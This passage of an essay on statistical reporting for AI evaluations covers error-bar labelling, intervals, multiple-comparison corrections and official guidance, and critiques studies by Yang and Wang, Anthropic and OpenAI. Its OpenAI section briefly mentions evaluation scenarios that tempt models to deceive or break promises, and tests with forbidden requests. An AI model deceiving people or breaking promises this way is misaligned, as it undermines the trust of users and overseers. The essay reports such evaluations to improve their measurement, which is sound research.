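Miller's 2024 recommendations deal mainly with calculation, while conference checklists are broader. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019 that covers models, data, code and procedures. Under the 2025 version, authors should also make clear whether error bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for suitably qualified claims. A separate NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows how to estimate each item's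 difficulty and split a score's variance into its sources.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, issued *Best Practice* in July 2026. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and on work by the UK AI Security Institute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a shorter list, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a detailed template for evaluation reports.

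| Guidance | Sample size and uncertainty | Choices, versions and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Standard errors, clustered where needed; power analysis | Paired comparisons on shared questions |
| NIST draft | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Qualified claims |
| International Network | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals; power analysis where possible | Model version, provider, settings, code version and full logs; human checks of the judge model |
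| *Evaluation Cards* | Reasons for the sample size, smallest detectable effect, dependence between results | Multiple comparisons, stopping rules and prespecified plans |
| *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* | Statistical test and decision rule, set in advance | Verbatim prompts, exact versions, exclusion rules and pilot history |
| ISED | Statistical uncertainty | Purpose, method, settings and conflicts of interest |

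All six ask for some account of uncertainty. They differ more in what they ask about the researcher's choices, which matter at least as much in an exploratory comparison. *Evaluation Cards* and Vaccaro's template fit the example best because they ask directly about multiple comparisons and about what the researcher did before collecting the data.

The official guidance fits this kind of comparison less well. The International Network's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as an acceptance rate does. NIST's draft mainly covers what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices apply to other properties.

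The network advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to do so on different items from those used for the final results, and this advice carries over easily to exploratory comparisons. It calls using the same items for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. In an acceptance experiment, that split may leave too few trials at the end. The network also says that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentage, so a researcher could tune the wording on 30 offers and keep several hundred for the comparison.

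### What the error bars show

Suppose a chart shows two independent rates with equal standard errors, and their error bars just touch. If the bars are 95% intervals, the p-value for the gap is about 0.006. If they extend one standard error either way, the p-value is about 0.16. The chart looks the same in both cases, so readers can't tell strong evidence from weak unless the bars are labelled.

Similarly, with 100 trials per cell in the example, bars of one standard error would run from 64.4% to 73.6% for the 69% group and from 74.9% to 83.1% for a group at 79%. The bars would not overlap, although the p-value for the gap is 0.11.

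In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that readers assume an error bar almost certainly contains the true value, whether it shows a confidence interval or a standard error. A bar of one standard error contains it only about 68% of the time. Arawjo found such bars, or bars with no clear label, in charts from several organisations. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error, and Scale AI gave a plus-or-minus figure without defining it. The research institute Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, from the evaluation group METR.

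Anthropic labelled some benchmark charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A reader can't tell from this whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or what the confidence level is. It's also unclear whether the bootstrap resampled only the answers to each problem, in which case the bars would leave out the variation between problems.

Arawjo is right that 95% intervals are the safer default for a chart. Labelled standard errors are still useful, because readers can combine two of them to get the uncertainty of a gap. But checking whether error bars overlap is unreliable with either kind, so a chart that compares models should plot the gap itself, with an interval.

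Arawjo also proposes a bar that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the 99.9% limits. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), fading bars like these led people to more accurate conclusions than ordinary error bars did. In the example, this would discourage readers from treating −5 as possible and −6 as impossible.

### Twenty beams and every count

In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested whether language models that can calculate a physical limit also reject a design that exceeds it (*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, 2026). Their problems involved steel beams under loads that would make them collapse, and turbine disks spinning fast enough to burst. In the main experiment, each of twelve models received 20 impossible and 20 possible beams, 18 impossible and 18 possible disks, and ten separate questions about the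 limit alone. Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams and calculated the limit accurately in all ten separate questions, but it rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams.

The counts let readers see choices that they couldn't see from percentages alone. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams and accepted 2, while the other 15 calls ended without an answer. Yang and Wang count unanswered calls as failures to reject, which gives a rejection rate of 15%. Excluding those calls would give 3 out of 5, or 60%. Either rule is defensible, and readers can calculate both rates from the counts in the paper.

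The statistical methods suit the design. Yang and Wang use Wilson intervals for single rates, and Newcombe intervals and exact McNemar tests for changes on the same items. In one follow-up, they reworded the instruction about when to decline, and Opus 5 rejected 10 of 20 impossible beams instead of 3. The p-value is 0.016, which is what McNemar's test gives when seven items change, all in the same direction. A separate verdict for each requested quantity, instead of one for the whole reply, raised the count to 14, but Yang and Wang report that this further gain is not significant at this sample size (p = 0.22).

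Yang and Wang applied Holm's correction to 40 paired tests, 28 of which they had fixed in writing before the main experiment. A prompt that penalised wrong answers raised Opus 5's rejections of impossible disks from 9 of 18 to all 18, but the adjusted p-value was 0.14. Only the larger change for Claude Opus 4.8, from 5 to 18, remained significant after the correction (adjusted p = 0.0095).

They also published the predictions that failed. They expected separate verdicts to recover at most 35% of the impossible disks that Opus 5 had missed, but separate verdicts recovered four of the five. On new designs, separate verdicts were no longer clearly better than the reworded instruction. When the prompt supplied the physical limit, the two formats differed on one of 80 comparisons, far below the 20-point difference that the written rule required. The gain on the original beams, which had been a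 candidate signal, did not carry over consistently.

Before collecting each stage's data, Yang and Wang wrote down the rules and recorded digital fingerprints of the files, which make later changes detectable. They still state that "this is not preregistration", because earlier results had shaped what they tested in later stages.

The study did not record dated model versions. Given the same prompt and the same 18 impossible disks, Opus 5 rejected 9 in the main experiment and 13 about nine days later. Chance or a change to the model could explain the difference. Yang and Wang reduced the problem by starting the versions they wanted to compare at the same time.

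The scoring of written explanations is also weaker than the scoring of verdicts. A text-matching rule sorted the replies, and a second language model checked a sample. The model's classification matched the rule's for 32 of 38 replies that the rule had classified as admitting the design was impossible. This 84% agreement was just below the 85% Yang and Wang had required, so they describe the support for the rule as partial. They add that no human checked either classification.

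### Practice at the laboratories

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a gap almost as large as the one in the example. In December 2025, Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Items were 6.63 percentage points more likely to sell when the seller's agent was Opus rather than Haiku (p = 0.057, with 1,150 observations).

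The post says that this difference is not statistically significant and describes the calculation in a footnote. It gives no interval, but the p-value implies one of roughly −0.2 to +13.5 points. Readers would learn much more from that interval than from the words "not statistically significant", because it shows that the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage to a large one.

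The lack of intervals matters more where Anthropic draws conclusions from non-significant results. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively were 5.2 points more likely to sell an item (p = 0.43), which implies an interval of about −8 to +18. Anthropic concludes that instructions didn't really matter and that model quality mattered much more. Opus agents did complete more deals and get better prices, but the estimated effects of model and instructions on the chance of a sale differ by only 1.4 points, and the data can't show which is larger.

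The finding that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice is also uncertain. Of 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred the result they got with Opus. The Wilson interval for that share is 42% to 76%, so it remains possible that a clear majority would notice.

The footnotes give p-values for ten effects, and the post mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Under Holm's method applied to all ten, only the number of completed deals would remain significant. The price results agree in direction, though they share much of their data. The reporting is otherwise good. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot, says participants chose to take part, accounts for repeated observations of the same person where it matters most, and links to an appendix with the data and full results.

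*Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) gives less statistical detail. In this exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The report describes 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or break a promise. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates. The text reports almost no difference between the two companies' models but gives no interval.

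That makes 1,300 runs per model but only 13 scenarios. If the gap between two models varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the average gap would be about 12 points. Treating all the runs as independent would give a margin of only 2.3 points at rates near 10%. The larger margin applies to any claim about stressful situations beyond these 13. OpenAI recognised part of the problem. It noted that a few scenarios could dominate the average, so it also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

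OpenAI's check of its automated grader is the most useful part of the report. In a test of 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reread many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the difference. The grader often missed refusals that redirected the user instead of declining bluntly, and the Claude models gave more of these. An interval around the original scores would not have revealed these errors. The report doesn't give the number of replies reread or an error rate for each model, so readers can't correct the scores themselves.

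| Behavioural comparison | Sample size | Uncertainty in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang: impossible designs rejected | 20 beams and 18 disks per model | Intervals and exact tests |
| Anthropic: items sold by Opus and Haiku | 1,150 observations, 69 sellers | p-value |
| Anthropic: preferred agent | 17 of 28 people | p-value |
| OpenAI: scheming | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | None |
| OpenAI: resistance to forbidden requests | 60 questions, about 20 variations each | None |
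| OpenAI: refusals of factual questions | Not stated | None |

OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said it had developed many of the tests against its own models, which makes comparisons between companies less fair. These warnings help, but readers can't judge from them whether a gap of 3 points or 15 would be surprising.

### The example written twice

A writer in a hurry might report the example like this:

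> Model A is more suspicious of offers than its rivals. It accepted only 69% of them, while other models accepted as many as 76%.

Both percentages are correct, but "suspicious" implies a motive that nobody measured, and "than its rivals" presents the result of one set of trials as a general fact about the models. "As many as" draws attention to the largest gap and away from the model at 71%.

A sound version needs details that the original summary lacks. The following report invents them, apart from the percentages, and keeps the assumption of independent trials:

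> In an exploratory comparison, models A, B, C and D accepted 69, 71, 74 and 76 of 100 offers, respectively. Each model received its own random sample of 100 offers from the same pool and answered each offer once. Nobody had predicted that A would come last. The largest of the six gaps, between A and D, is 7 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval −5 to +19, not adjusted for picking the largest gap). With samples of this size, the highest and lowest of four identical models would differ by about 9 points on average. These data neither show that A accepts offers less often nor rule out a sizeable difference. All offers used one wording. A program read each answer from a yes-or-no field, and all 400 replies were readable and are included. The repository contains the prompts, settings, dated model versions and replies. The next test will compare A with D on new offers in ten wordings, with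 2,650 trials per model and a plan registered in advance.

If the four models had answered the same 100 offers, the report would instead need a paired interval, along with the number of offers that only A accepted and the number that only D accepted. If a judge model had scored free-text replies, the report would also need the judge's error rates on each model's replies.

A two-sentence report can still be accurate: "Four models each accepted between 69 and 76 of 100 offers, a spread that chance alone would often produce. We plan a larger test of the models with the lowest and highest acceptance rates."

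### Small teams and early warnings

Most of this list is unlikely to take a small team longer than the experiment itself. The script that ran the trials already contains the prompts and settings, and it can save the counts, dates and model names as it runs. Computing an interval takes one line of code. Collecting human labels and testing additional wordings take more time, and a team may reasonably leave them for the follow-up.

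The standards allow for incomplete reporting to some extent. ISED says that disclosure expectations should be proportionate. Under the checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, researchers can write "unmeasured" beside any item they cannot fill in, and that counts as reporting it. For the 69% versus 71–76% comparison, "judge accuracy: unmeasured" would show readers which explanation to check first. The International Network acknowledges that some evaluators have few resources, but does not say which items they should prioritise.

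A report can sensibly start with what only the researcher knows, such as the number of distinct offers, the abandoned prompts, the exclusions and when someone first noticed the 69% group. Readers can't reconstruct these details, though they can calculate an interval from the counts. The exact model version also belongs near the top, because it may be impossible to recover after an update.

A more serious worry is that readers may miss an early warning, the one result that matters, among pages of caveats. Even a careful paper like Yang and Wang's, which has at least 35 supplementary tables, can become hard to use. Their abstract avoids the problem by opening with the failure and its practical consequence and leaving the details for later. A warning about the 69% group could follow the same order, with the observation and its exploratory status in the first sentence and the reason for concern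 in the second.

An interval can also show that a large gap is still possible. The range of −5 to +19 points includes a gap of 15, so someone who would change a deployment over a gap that large has a reason to run the next test soon.
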